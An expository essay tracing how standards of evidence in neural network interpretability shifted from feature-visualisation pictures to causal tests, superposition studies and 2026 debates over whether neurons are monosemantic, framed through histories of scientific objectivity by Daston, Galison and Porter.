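# How standards of evidence in neural network interpretability changed, 2013 to 2026

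## Neural networks, interpretability claims and the history of scientific objectivity

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. The procedure runs the network on many examples, measures the error in each output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large networks have many billions of weights. Engineers can look up any of them, but they cannot tell just by reading them what the network has learned or why it gave a particular answer.

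Researchers have offered different kinds of evidence on those questions. Around 2013, a striking picture of what made one part of a network respond could be a paper's main evidence. Critics later asked for control experiments and interventions on the network, and later still for tests against known answers and simpler methods. Researchers kept using the older kinds of evidence too. Other sciences have had similar disputes about what a picture or a number can prove, and historians have studied several of them closely.

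### A network small enough to read

Take a network whose input is a grid of three by three pixels, each dark (0) or lit (1), and whose task is to recognise a plus sign. Its units, called neurons, stand in two layers. Neurons in the first layer take their inputs from the pixels, and the neuron in the second layer takes its inputs from the first. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a fixed offset and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. That output is the neuron's activation for the grid in question. Three neurons, V, H and C, make up the first layer, and P gives the network's answer:

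- V = max(0, sum of the middle column − 2)
- H = max(0, sum of the middle row − 2)
- C = the top-left pixel
- P = max(0, V + H + 0 × C − 1)

V has an activation of 1 when all three pixels of the middle column are lit, and 0 otherwise. H does the same for the middle row. P is 1 only when V and H are both 1, so the network outputs 1 for a plus sign and 0 for a single bar. C copies one corner of the grid, but its weight into P is zero, so it has no effect on the output.

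A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. A single neuron, V, represents the feature "there is a vertical bar in the middle". The number of complete bars is also a feature, but no single neuron in the first layer represents it. It equals V + H, which mathematicians would call a direction across two neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that someone claims carries out one identifiable computation. Here V, H and P form a plus-sign circuit that does not include C.

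Real networks are harder to interpret for reasons besides their size. Training sets the weights, so no designer can explain what a given neuron is for, and a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In a language model, each neuron also has a separate activation at every position in the text. Nothing comes labelled V or H, so a researcher has to propose a label and then defend it.

### Four claims about a part of a network

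The defence depends on what the label asserts. Four assertions are common, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a part of the network responds to something. A researcher who feeds the network vertical bars and sees the activation of V rise can report that V responds to vertical bars. The strength of this evidence depends on the range of inputs tested. V responds just as strongly to a letter T and to a completely lit grid, but a researcher who tested only bars would not discover this.

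A researcher may instead claim that the activations contain information about some property. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from the activations. A probe on this network's first layer would recover the top-left pixel perfectly because C copies it, so the claim would be true even though the network does not use the pixel.

To show that a part of the network causes a behaviour, an experimenter has to change that part. When the input is a plus sign, forcing V to 0 changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while forcing C to 0 has no effect. Such results hold for the inputs and replacement values tested. If the grid has only a horizontal bar, V is already 0, so forcing it to 0 has no effect, but forcing it to 1 makes the network wrongly report a plus sign.

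The claim that an explanation is complete requires the most evidence. "The network detects a vertical bar and a horizontal bar, and answers 1 when they cross, that is, for a plus sign" is wrong as a full account, although it agrees with everything in the last three paragraphs about what V, H and P do. The four corner pixels don't affect the answer, so the network outputs 1 for 16 of the 512 possible grids, and only one of those 16 is a clean plus sign. One counterexample refutes a claim of completeness. Confirming such a claim here means checking all 512 grids, which is easy, but nobody can check every photograph or every paragraph of text.

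None of these claims follows from a weaker one. C responds to the corner pixel and contains information about it, but has no effect on the output. V causes the output, but a description that mentions V can still leave out most of the inputs that produce a 1. A recurring complaint in interpretability is that an author has shown one of these claims but written as if they had shown another.

### Atlases and their makers

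Scientists in other fields faced a related problem when they had to choose pictures to represent a varied subject. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described how those choices changed between the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, in the essay *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) and the book *Objectivity* (2007). Their examples came from anatomy, botany, X-rays and particle physics. They did not write about interpretability research in either work, and the comparison with it is this report's.

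Daston and Galison worked from scientific atlases, the large illustrated volumes in which a discipline collects its standard images of things such as bones, plants, clouds or particle tracks. No two livers or orchids are alike, so raw nature is too varied for science to use directly. Every science therefore needs what Daston and Galison call "working objects", which may be atlas images, type specimens or laboratory processes. These fall between raw nature and concepts or theories, and are the shared material from which scientists form concepts. A beginner who studies an atlas learns which objects count as typical and how to look at them. The compiler has to decide which specimen to show and from what angle, and Daston and Galison's history is largely about how compilers justified that decision.

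Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, took great care to make the skeletons in his 1747 atlas accurate. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up and checked the position of its hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. To keep his artist, Jan Wandelaar, from misjudging the proportions, Albinus put up two grids, one 4 Rhenish feet from the skeleton and the other 40, and had him draw square by square from the spot where the two lined up. Albinus had chosen a male skeleton of middle height and good proportions, and he had its remaining faults "mended" in the figure, as a portrait painter mends a blemish. He saw no conflict between exactness and perfection, because he meant to show the human skeleton in general.

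Daston and Galison call this ideal truth-to-nature. Its followers wanted to show the perfected type behind individual specimens, and they took pride in the judgement this required. Some drew composites or corrected figures, but the British anatomist William Hunter published images of individual pregnant wombs in 1774, meaning each to represent pregnant women in general. He insisted that he showed each object exactly as he had seen it, yet he injected one womb with spirits to restore the shape he thought it had when he first opened the body. Images like Hunter's are exemplars, single cases that stand for a class, and their value depends on how well the person who chose them knew the class.

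From the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists began to distrust that kind of judgement, including their own. In 1896 M. Allen Starr published photographs of nerve cells under the microscope because, in his view, all drawings of them involved "a personal element of interpretation". In his 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs, Erwin Christeller removed dust and crack lines from his photographs but left the torn edges of the tissue visible to show that he had not improved anything. He granted that drawings were often better in other respects, but he thought photographs far superior as proof and accepted their crude colour. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity, meaning recording by fixed procedure with as little human choice as possible.

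Photography did not create the ideal, and using a machine did not guarantee that an illustrator followed it. William Cheselden drew skeletons with a camera obscura in 1733 but held to the older ideal, correcting their defects and taking personal responsibility for every line. The physiologist Otto Funke followed the newer ideal in the 1850s while drawing crystals from blood by hand. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, describes how Funke included a yellow tinge at the edge of the view that he knew to be a fault of the lens. The procedures also still involved judgement. Christeller watched his photographers and colour engravers continuously and gave them detailed instructions. Daston and Galison conclude that no technique ever produced the picture free of interpretation that its advocates hoped for.

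Strict recording also made it hard for readers to tell normal variation from disease. Rudolf Grashey, who compiled X-ray atlases in the early twentieth century, found that no single image could separate healthy skulls from diseased ones, because healthy skulls vary so much. He printed a range of unusual but normal cases and left readers to learn the boundaries. A 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms, recordings of electrical activity in the brain, explicitly aimed to train its readers. It recommended measurements where possible, but described the most valuable instrument as a "seeing eye" that came from complete familiarity with the material. In 1992 Daston and Galison described this as a transfer of responsibility from author to reader. In their later work they called it trained judgment, meaning reliance on experts who have learned to tell real patterns from artefacts.

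Unlike Albinus, the expert in this third ideal wants to see a particular object rather than an ideal one. Two radiologists of the 1960s, Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, edited their images of skulls because they held that a purely natural picture could hide the one lesion that mattered. As Galison points out, they were looking for the tumour in a particular skull. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, likewise admitted some "subjectivity" in removing what they knew to be artefacts of their instrument.

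### What each ideal was meant to prevent

In a later talk, *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison (2019) restated the history in terms of fear. On his account, each ideal is a remedy for a specific way knowledge might go wrong. An eighteenth-century botanist feared that among half-eaten and sunburnt clovers he would miss the form that united them, so he drew that form. This worked while a few recognised masters did the drawing. When many scientists published their own ideal hearts and skulls, the ideals contradicted one another, and readers had no way to choose between them. Fearing such clashing inventions, scientists turned to copying by procedure. This produced an endless supply of faithful images in which nobody could tell a tumour from a harmless variation, or a real signal from a misfiring instrument. Scientists then turned to training. Electroencephalographers offered a course of several weeks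 and promised that ordinary students would learn to tell types of seizure apart without being geniuses.

Under this scheme, one can ask of any rule of evidence which mistake its supporters wanted to prevent. The scheme also explains why a rule that works against one mistake can encourage another. Galison illustrated this with the Event Horizon Telescope, a black hole imaging project he took part in. Its data are so sparse and noisy that astronomers can't produce an image without some prior assumption about what the object looks like. But if the assumption is too strong, they see their own expectation reflected back, which Galison compares to Narcissus at the spring. The collaboration split the imaging work among teams that kept their results secret from one another until they compared them, and it varied the assumptions to see how much of the image stayed the same. Researchers who make a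 picture of a neuron's preferred input face a similar choice, since the picture depends partly on constraints they supply.

### One good picture or many counts

A history based on atlases, which are full of images, largely leaves out scientists who distrusted images altogether. Galison had written about such a group in an earlier book on particle physics, *Image and Logic* (1997), which he outlined in *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999). He describes two traditions of instruments. The first began with the cloud chamber, in which a passing particle leaves a visible trail of droplets, and continued with photographic emulsions and the bubble chamber. The second began with the Geiger–Müller counter and continued with spark chambers and wire chambers, electronic devices that registered particles without photographing a full track. Teachers passed on each tradition's techniques and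 style of argument to their students.

The two groups disagreed about what could establish that a particle existed. Physicists with cloud chambers looked for what American Scientist, in its review of the book, calls "golden events", single photographs clear enough to settle the matter. Those with counters thought a single event meant little and argued from the accumulation of many. They also had practical objections to cloud chambers. According to Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters*, most particles passed through a cloud chamber undetected, and analysis depended on women specially trained to scan thousands of photographs. Counters were faster and cheaper, and their data were easier to analyse.

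Each side had a point, because a detailed picture can reveal something that nobody thought to count, and counting can show whether it happens more often than chance would produce. Galison dates the merging of the traditions to the last quarter of the century, but David Gooding, who reviewed the book alongside that outline, sees the convergence starting by the 1960s. Gooding's example is the time projection chamber, a detector that combined electronic counting with computer analysis to give three-dimensional images of large numbers of events.

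The counter physicists wanted numbers because they thought single events unreliable. Theodore Porter, another historian, emphasizes a different motive. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that experts adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders do not trust them, a thesis he restated in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He calls quantification a "technology of distance" because explicit, impersonal methods suit larger audiences who have no reason to take anyone's word, whereas people in a close-knit group can rely on skill and unspoken understanding.

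His main case is cost-benefit analysis in the United States, which was developed by the Army Corps of Engineers rather than by economists. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, went to congressional hearings and made the engineers explain their sampling and their interest rates. Rival agencies caused the Corps even more trouble. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation each wanted to build the same dam, and their different methods of measuring benefits gave contradictory results. The open fight lasted more than a decade, and by the end uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another.

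Porter treats numbers as a sign of weakness as much as of authority. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often misled investors and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators feared a loss of confidence and imposed standard categories anyway. Porter adds that accountants still exercise judgement under the rules, where it is harder to see, and that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. He extends the argument to science through the psychologists, whose publication manual in the 1970s told authors to treat a significance test like an income tax return and take no more than was due. This extension is less secure than his history of dams, because scientists can also have good technical reasons to count. Even so, a figure may satisfy a distrustful audience because everyone computes it the same way, but be poor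 evidence for the claim at issue.

### Objections to the scheme

Daston and Galison describe their three ideals as overlapping, although readers sometimes take them as periods, with one ending as the next begins. In their 1992 essay, they describe the order among the older kinds of image as a tendency and note that several of them coexisted. In his chapter in Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), Galison states that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it, and in 2019 he called his own dates arbitrary and overly precise.

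Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the 1906 Nobel Prize for work on the nervous system. Golgi believed the brain was a single connected net, and he showed pictures that he described as made according to nature but less complicated than nature. Cajal, who thought the brain consisted of nearly independent cells, reported that he could hardly stay in his seat. Galison reads the quarrel as a conflict between the older ideal of truth-to-nature and mechanical objectivity, which had appeared half a century earlier. Golgi thought his simplification brought out what was really there, while Cajal saw a theory imposed on the specimen.

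A review of *Objectivity* in American Scientist (2008) points out that field guides to birds and plants still print a composite, an ideal member of the species, because it helps people identify what they see. The reviewer also objects to the book's choice of material. Scientists have pursued objectivity through statistical analysis as well as images, and the reviewer holds that historians have shown the statistical route to be just as important. Daston and Galison do discuss one movement away from pictures, which they call structural objectivity. Henri Poincaré, Gottlob Frege and others tried to confine science to logical relations that would be the same for every thinker. But the book leaves most of the history of statistics to Porter and others.

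*Image and Logic* has also had critics. *Peter Galison, Image and Logic* (2000), a book review, cites an article by Kent Staley titled "What's Wrong with Galison's Image/Logic Distinction?" The distinction may not be sharp, because a single photograph is convincing only if ordinary processes very rarely produce one like it, and judging how rarely is a statistical question. The preference for pictures or for counts may describe how physicists worked and presented their results better than it describes the logic of their arguments.

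These objections weaken the scheme more as a chronology than as a vocabulary for describing the reasons people give for accepting or rejecting evidence. The comparison with interpretability is worth trying in that second sense, however well it turns out to fit.

In *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison considers neural networks from the point of view of the scientists who use them. He describes how astronomers with more galaxies than they could sort first recruited hundreds of thousands of volunteers to classify them, then trained networks to do it. The networks agreed with experts on the cases the experts had checked, but the astronomers could not find out how a network had reached its answer. Galison doubted that even excellent prediction would satisfy a scientist in that position. Two of his listeners objected. Neil Gershenfeld pointed to autoencoders, which compress their input through a narrow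 internal layer, and said that people had found the resulting representations interpretable. W. Daniel Hillis doubted that human experts were any easier to interpret, since people often explain a decision with a made-up story unrelated to how they reached it. Galison conceded the point about people, but said that those who did much of the imaging work had been unable to figure out how such networks reached their answers.

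## Pictures of what neurons respond to

The astronomers in Galison's talk could not find out how their networks sorted galaxies. Computer scientists had by then worked on the same problem for about a decade, mostly with image classifiers, and much of their early evidence consisted of pictures of what a single neuron responds to. To make such a picture, they could search a collection of photographs for those that activated the neuron most, or have a computer compose a new image that activated it even more.

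### Found images and composed images

To find dataset examples, a researcher runs a large collection of images, often ImageNet's more than a million labelled photographs, through the network and prints the nine or so that activate a neuron most. Nobody retouches these images, so they have some of the appeal that Christeller saw in photographs of torn tissue. But each photograph contains many things, so if all nine show a dog on a lawn, the neuron may respond to dogs, to grass or to the combination. The top nine also don't show which inputs activate the neuron moderately.

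Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the second method in 2009, and it later became known as feature visualisation. The computer starts from random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. For every pixel it calculates whether a brighter or darker value would raise the neuron's activation, shifts the pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. Mathematicians call this gradient ascent. Left to itself, the procedure usually ends in a fine-grained pattern that looks like static to a person, even though the activation is very high. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images and look for the image x with the highest value of

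a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some standard, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The neuron V from the three-by-three network shows how much the picture depends on R. V adds up the middle column and ignores the other six pixels. Suppose each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1 and starts at random, and that the computer maximises V's total before the cut-off at 0. With no penalty, the middle column turns white and the other pixels keep their random values, so the picture is a bar surrounded by noise. A small penalty on total brightness turns the other pixels dark and leaves a clean bar. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, a common way to suppress noise, gives a white square, because its neighbouring pixels do not differ. V has an activation of 1 for all three pictures, and the penalty alone accounts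 for the differences between them.

A researcher who chooses a penalty is in some ways like Albinus when he had the faults of his skeleton mended. Researchers often choose a penalty because they like the pictures it gives. Their method looks more like mechanical objectivity than his did, because the computer applies the same penalty to every neuron, whereas Albinus made his corrections by eye, one at a time.

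### From single neurons to an atlas

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took the nine existing photographs that most strongly activated each neuron and traced the activation back through the layers to show which parts of each photograph had produced it. One neuron's nine photographs seemed to have little in common until the tracing highlighted the grass in the background. The pictures also led them to suspect that an influential earlier network sampled the image too coarsely in its first layer. When they made the sampling finer, accuracy improved.

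"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also tested its pictures by sliding a grey square across photographs and measuring the neuron's activation at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the tracing had marked, which was good evidence that the neuron depended on that region.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and colleagues released software that displayed every neuron's response to a live webcam. By moving in front of the camera, they found a neuron that responded to faces, although the training labels had no face category. They also composed images to show what a neuron responds to, using several constraints, including one that blurred the image and one that blanked out dim pixels. To set the strengths of these constraints, they tried 300 random combinations and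 kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles. They would therefore have rejected a combination that showed the neuron accurately but gave an unrecognisable image.

Two years later Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal Distill. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had designed in 2014, and their clear, colourful pictures made the method widely known. They argued that composing an image could separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely occur alongside them. The photographs that activated one neuron most strongly showed baseballs, but the image composed for it showed stripes. They kept the images legible by shifting, rotating and rescaling them slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after these changes could build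 up. They avoided stronger constraints, such as a second network trained to produce realistic photographs, because viewers would not be able to tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study.

Olah and his co-authors also generated sets of images for individual neurons, using a method that favored differences between the images in a set. For most neurons, the images were variations on a theme. For one neuron, they showed two kinds of animal face and the bodies of cars. The researchers took such mixtures as a hint that single neurons might be the wrong units to study.

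Shan Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Activation Atlas*, studied combinations of neurons. They collected activations from a million images, laid them out on a plane so that similar patterns lay close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They then averaged the patterns in each cell and generated an image to represent the average, so each image is a composite that may not match any actual photograph. The region for great white sharks included something like the stitching on a baseball, which suggested that the network might associate this pattern with sharks. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled it a great white shark. This test supported the idea without depending on any choice of penalty for generating images.

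### The evidence for curve detectors

By 2020 Olah's group, then at OpenAI, wanted to turn this work into something like a natural science. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their approach to early microscopy and put forward three claims. Features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined this family in a separate article, *Curve Detectors* (2020), and its sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021). Together the three articles offer seven kinds of evidence:

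- The composed image for each neuron contains little except curves at one orientation.
- The photographs that activate it most contain such curves. The researchers also sorted several hundred images by hand from across the range of activations, and found that strong activations almost always came from curves while weak ones had more varied causes.
- Plain drawings of arcs activate the neuron when they have the right orientation.
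- Rotating an image lowers the activation of one detector and raises that of the next, and the family as a whole covers every orientation.
- The neuron's positive weights connect it to earlier neurons that respond to lines and simpler curves along the same arc, and its negative weights to neurons that respond to the opposite curvature.
- Later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and other rounded shapes take input from the curve detectors.
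- Weights that the researchers wrote by hand, following the same plan, produce neurons that behave in much the same way.

Each piece of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The curves in a composed image might come from the penalty used to make it, so photographs, which involve no penalty, provide a check. Photographs of curves also contain other things, such as fur or rubber, which drawn arcs leave out. These tests all measure the neuron's responses, and explaining how it produces them requires examining the weights. The hand-written version is the hardest test to pass, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

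Curves suit this treatment unusually well. Two numbers, orientation and radius, describe an arc, so a researcher can draw a complete range of them. Nobody can do the same for cat faces. The two examples that shaped the field's later direction came from the deeper layers, where researchers had much less evidence.

### A cat, a car and some dogs

*Zoom In* described neuron 4e:55 as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A neuron that appears to respond to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The article denied that 4e:55 was responding to something cats and cars have in common, because the images composed to activate it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no shared feature that the researchers could see.

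The other example was a circuit in InceptionV1, where a neuron in one layer responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and Cammarata found no equally pure car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron connected strongly to several neurons whose pictures mostly showed dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs and then seemed to mix them again, so this looked like more than a failure to separate them.

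They called the phenomenon superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore spread a feature over many neurons that mainly respond to other things, and later layers could still recover it as long as the overlapping features seldom occurred together. Car and dog features, for example, could share neurons because photographs rarely show a car and a dog in the same spot.

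It was puzzling that one neuron responded to both cats and cars, and the circuit seemed to explain why. If that explanation was right, reading a network one neuron at a time would not work, because the things that shared a neuron would be unrelated.

### Superposition in small networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built very small networks to find out whether training can produce such packing. They generated data with n features, each either absent (0) or present with a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the original list. Its output was max(0, WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of features, W is the weight matrix and b contains a fixed offset for each feature.

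The smallest version has two features and one number to store them in. The network can reserve the number for x₁ and always guess the average for x₂. Or it can store x₁ − x₂ and rebuild the features as max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). This shared scheme is exact when only one feature is present and fails when both are. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4 for the reserved scheme and p²/3 for the shared one. Sharing is far better at p = 0.1, where its error is about 0.003 compared with 0.031, but much worse at p = 1, where its error is about 0.333 compared with 0.083. The errors are equal at p = 4/7.

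Elhage and his colleagues found the same pattern in larger cases. They trained networks to represent five features using only two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

These experiments showed that superposition can happen and that ordinary training produces it under the right conditions. They could not show that 4e:55 was an example, because Elhage and his colleagues had made up the features in their experiments and knew all of them, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1.

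Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. In the simplest case, a network has two neurons and two features, and it stores one feature as the sum of the neurons and the other as the difference between them. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the network doesn't store more features than it has neurons.

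Many researchers nevertheless thought this explanation was likely, and evidence from language models seemed to support it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They, and then much of the field, turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned list.

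### Cammarata's new reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected both of the founding examples he had helped to publish. By then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He called the piece an informal research essay and a working hypothesis.

In Nick Cammarata's new reading, neuron 4e:55 responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car. Foxes, rising flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it, according to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press account of his essay. Another press account, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how the earlier pictures could have misled. Gradient ascent maximizes activation by any available route, and because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in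 the generated images. Cammarata's group adjusted the constraints so that the optimization stayed closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and it also studied the images that suppressed the neuron most.

This is better evidence than the original pictures because it covers images beyond cats and cars and includes shapes that lower the activation. But "V shape" is a broad label, and a determined observer can find a V in many things, perhaps including the furry legs in the 2020 pictures. A stricter test would use plain V shapes drawn at many angles and sizes, as was done with curves.

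According to 雷峰网, Cammarata's group made a similar correction to the interpretation of the dog neurons. The group traced the circuit, switched parts of it off, and concluded that these neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking into the lens. Later layers use this information to recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the particular combination in which the car had supposedly been hidden, so nothing supports the idea that the network stores the car there and retrieves it later. He describes the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition.

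He also retrained InceptionV1 with a modern design, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the new model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly interpretable too. Smaller models had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. He therefore attributes the difficulty of interpreting the original's deep layers to flaws in its design, and says weak visualisation tools made the problem look worse.

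To test the effect of a severe shortage of neurons, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks short of neurons combine unrelated features in single neurons, this one should have done so. 雷峰网 reports that the ten neurons instead became more general, and that one covered the range of curves that ten separate detectors had handled before. This is evidence against neurons in that layer combining features arbitrarily, but its strength depends on how rare the layer's features are, because Elhage's networks tended to overlap features only when those features were rare.

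Cammarata explains neurons with mixed responses through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its response during training from one thing to something closely related, and then from there to something else. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last of these responses would call the neuron polysemantic. The explanation could be tested by checking the order in which responses appear during training, but a picture of the finished neuron does not show that order.

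### How many neurons have one job?

Neurons in recent language models can output negative as well as positive values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. His group estimated that roughly 90% of its poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar findings for models with trillions of parameters. The tools he worked with at OpenAI in 2023 had explained about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure, but DeepTech points out that the models, tools and criteria all differ, so the two figures don't show a trend.

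The 90% figure also depends on how a job is defined. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor has to decide how weak a response to count and whether ships and steam engines are one thing. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in smaller, closely examined samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He attaches little importance to a single score and included one because early reviewers of the draft felt unanchored without it, whereas the experts Porter described adopted numbers to satisfy sceptical outsiders.

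Reactions were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

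Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons with a response that someone can name, while Hilton's is how much of a model's working anyone can explain, which is much closer to a claim of completeness. A reader with an accurate label for every neuron in a language model would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce one sentence. Potts's complaint that the essay was a hunch was fair for the language models in October, when the results were preliminary, but it is less fair for the retrained image models.

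Some of the case for neurons in language models came before the essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can have as few parts as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Goodfire's technical results followed in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero for each token, the model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe.

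Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations by the role they played, rather than relying on whether its examples looked alike. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They make a more cautious claim than the essay's title, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

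In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In every family of conventional models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. That number matters more than the share to someone tracing how a model chose a word. Its growth is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects readable neurons to make a large model readable, although it is not evidence about whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

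### What a neuron adds to the output

All the pictures in this history, and most of the written descriptions, concern what makes a neuron active. The post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines how a neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The residual stream is a running total that passes through all the layers, and the model produces its next word from it. Because the neuron's list is fixed, a researcher can ask which words it makes more likely.

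Shone and Dunlap answer three objections to studying neurons, one of which is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

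Because of the words "at once", the 1% excludes a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, although many people would call that neuron polysemantic. The figure shows that a neuron's contribution to a given prediction can usually be interpreted, which is a weaker claim than saying the neuron always has the same meaning.

The second objection is that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, so no one could follow it through the network. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's experiments largely confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a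 person could still make sense of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) went on to try neurons in safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Superposition may occur elsewhere in a model even if it is mostly absent from neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. The argument is about what efficient training should produce, and sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream if it is right. Neurons also do not always give the best explanations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons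 captured less of the network's function than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1, also has an outdated design.

### What one exemplar can establish

Nobody disputes that 4e:55 has a high activation for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. An example is good evidence for this kind of fact, and one neuron is enough to show that such neurons exist. Researchers also called the cat faces and car fronts "unrelated", but their evidence for this was weak because they had only looked for a shared property in a handful of pictures and not found one. Someone who sorts images by the names of objects could easily miss a shared property such as a V shape.

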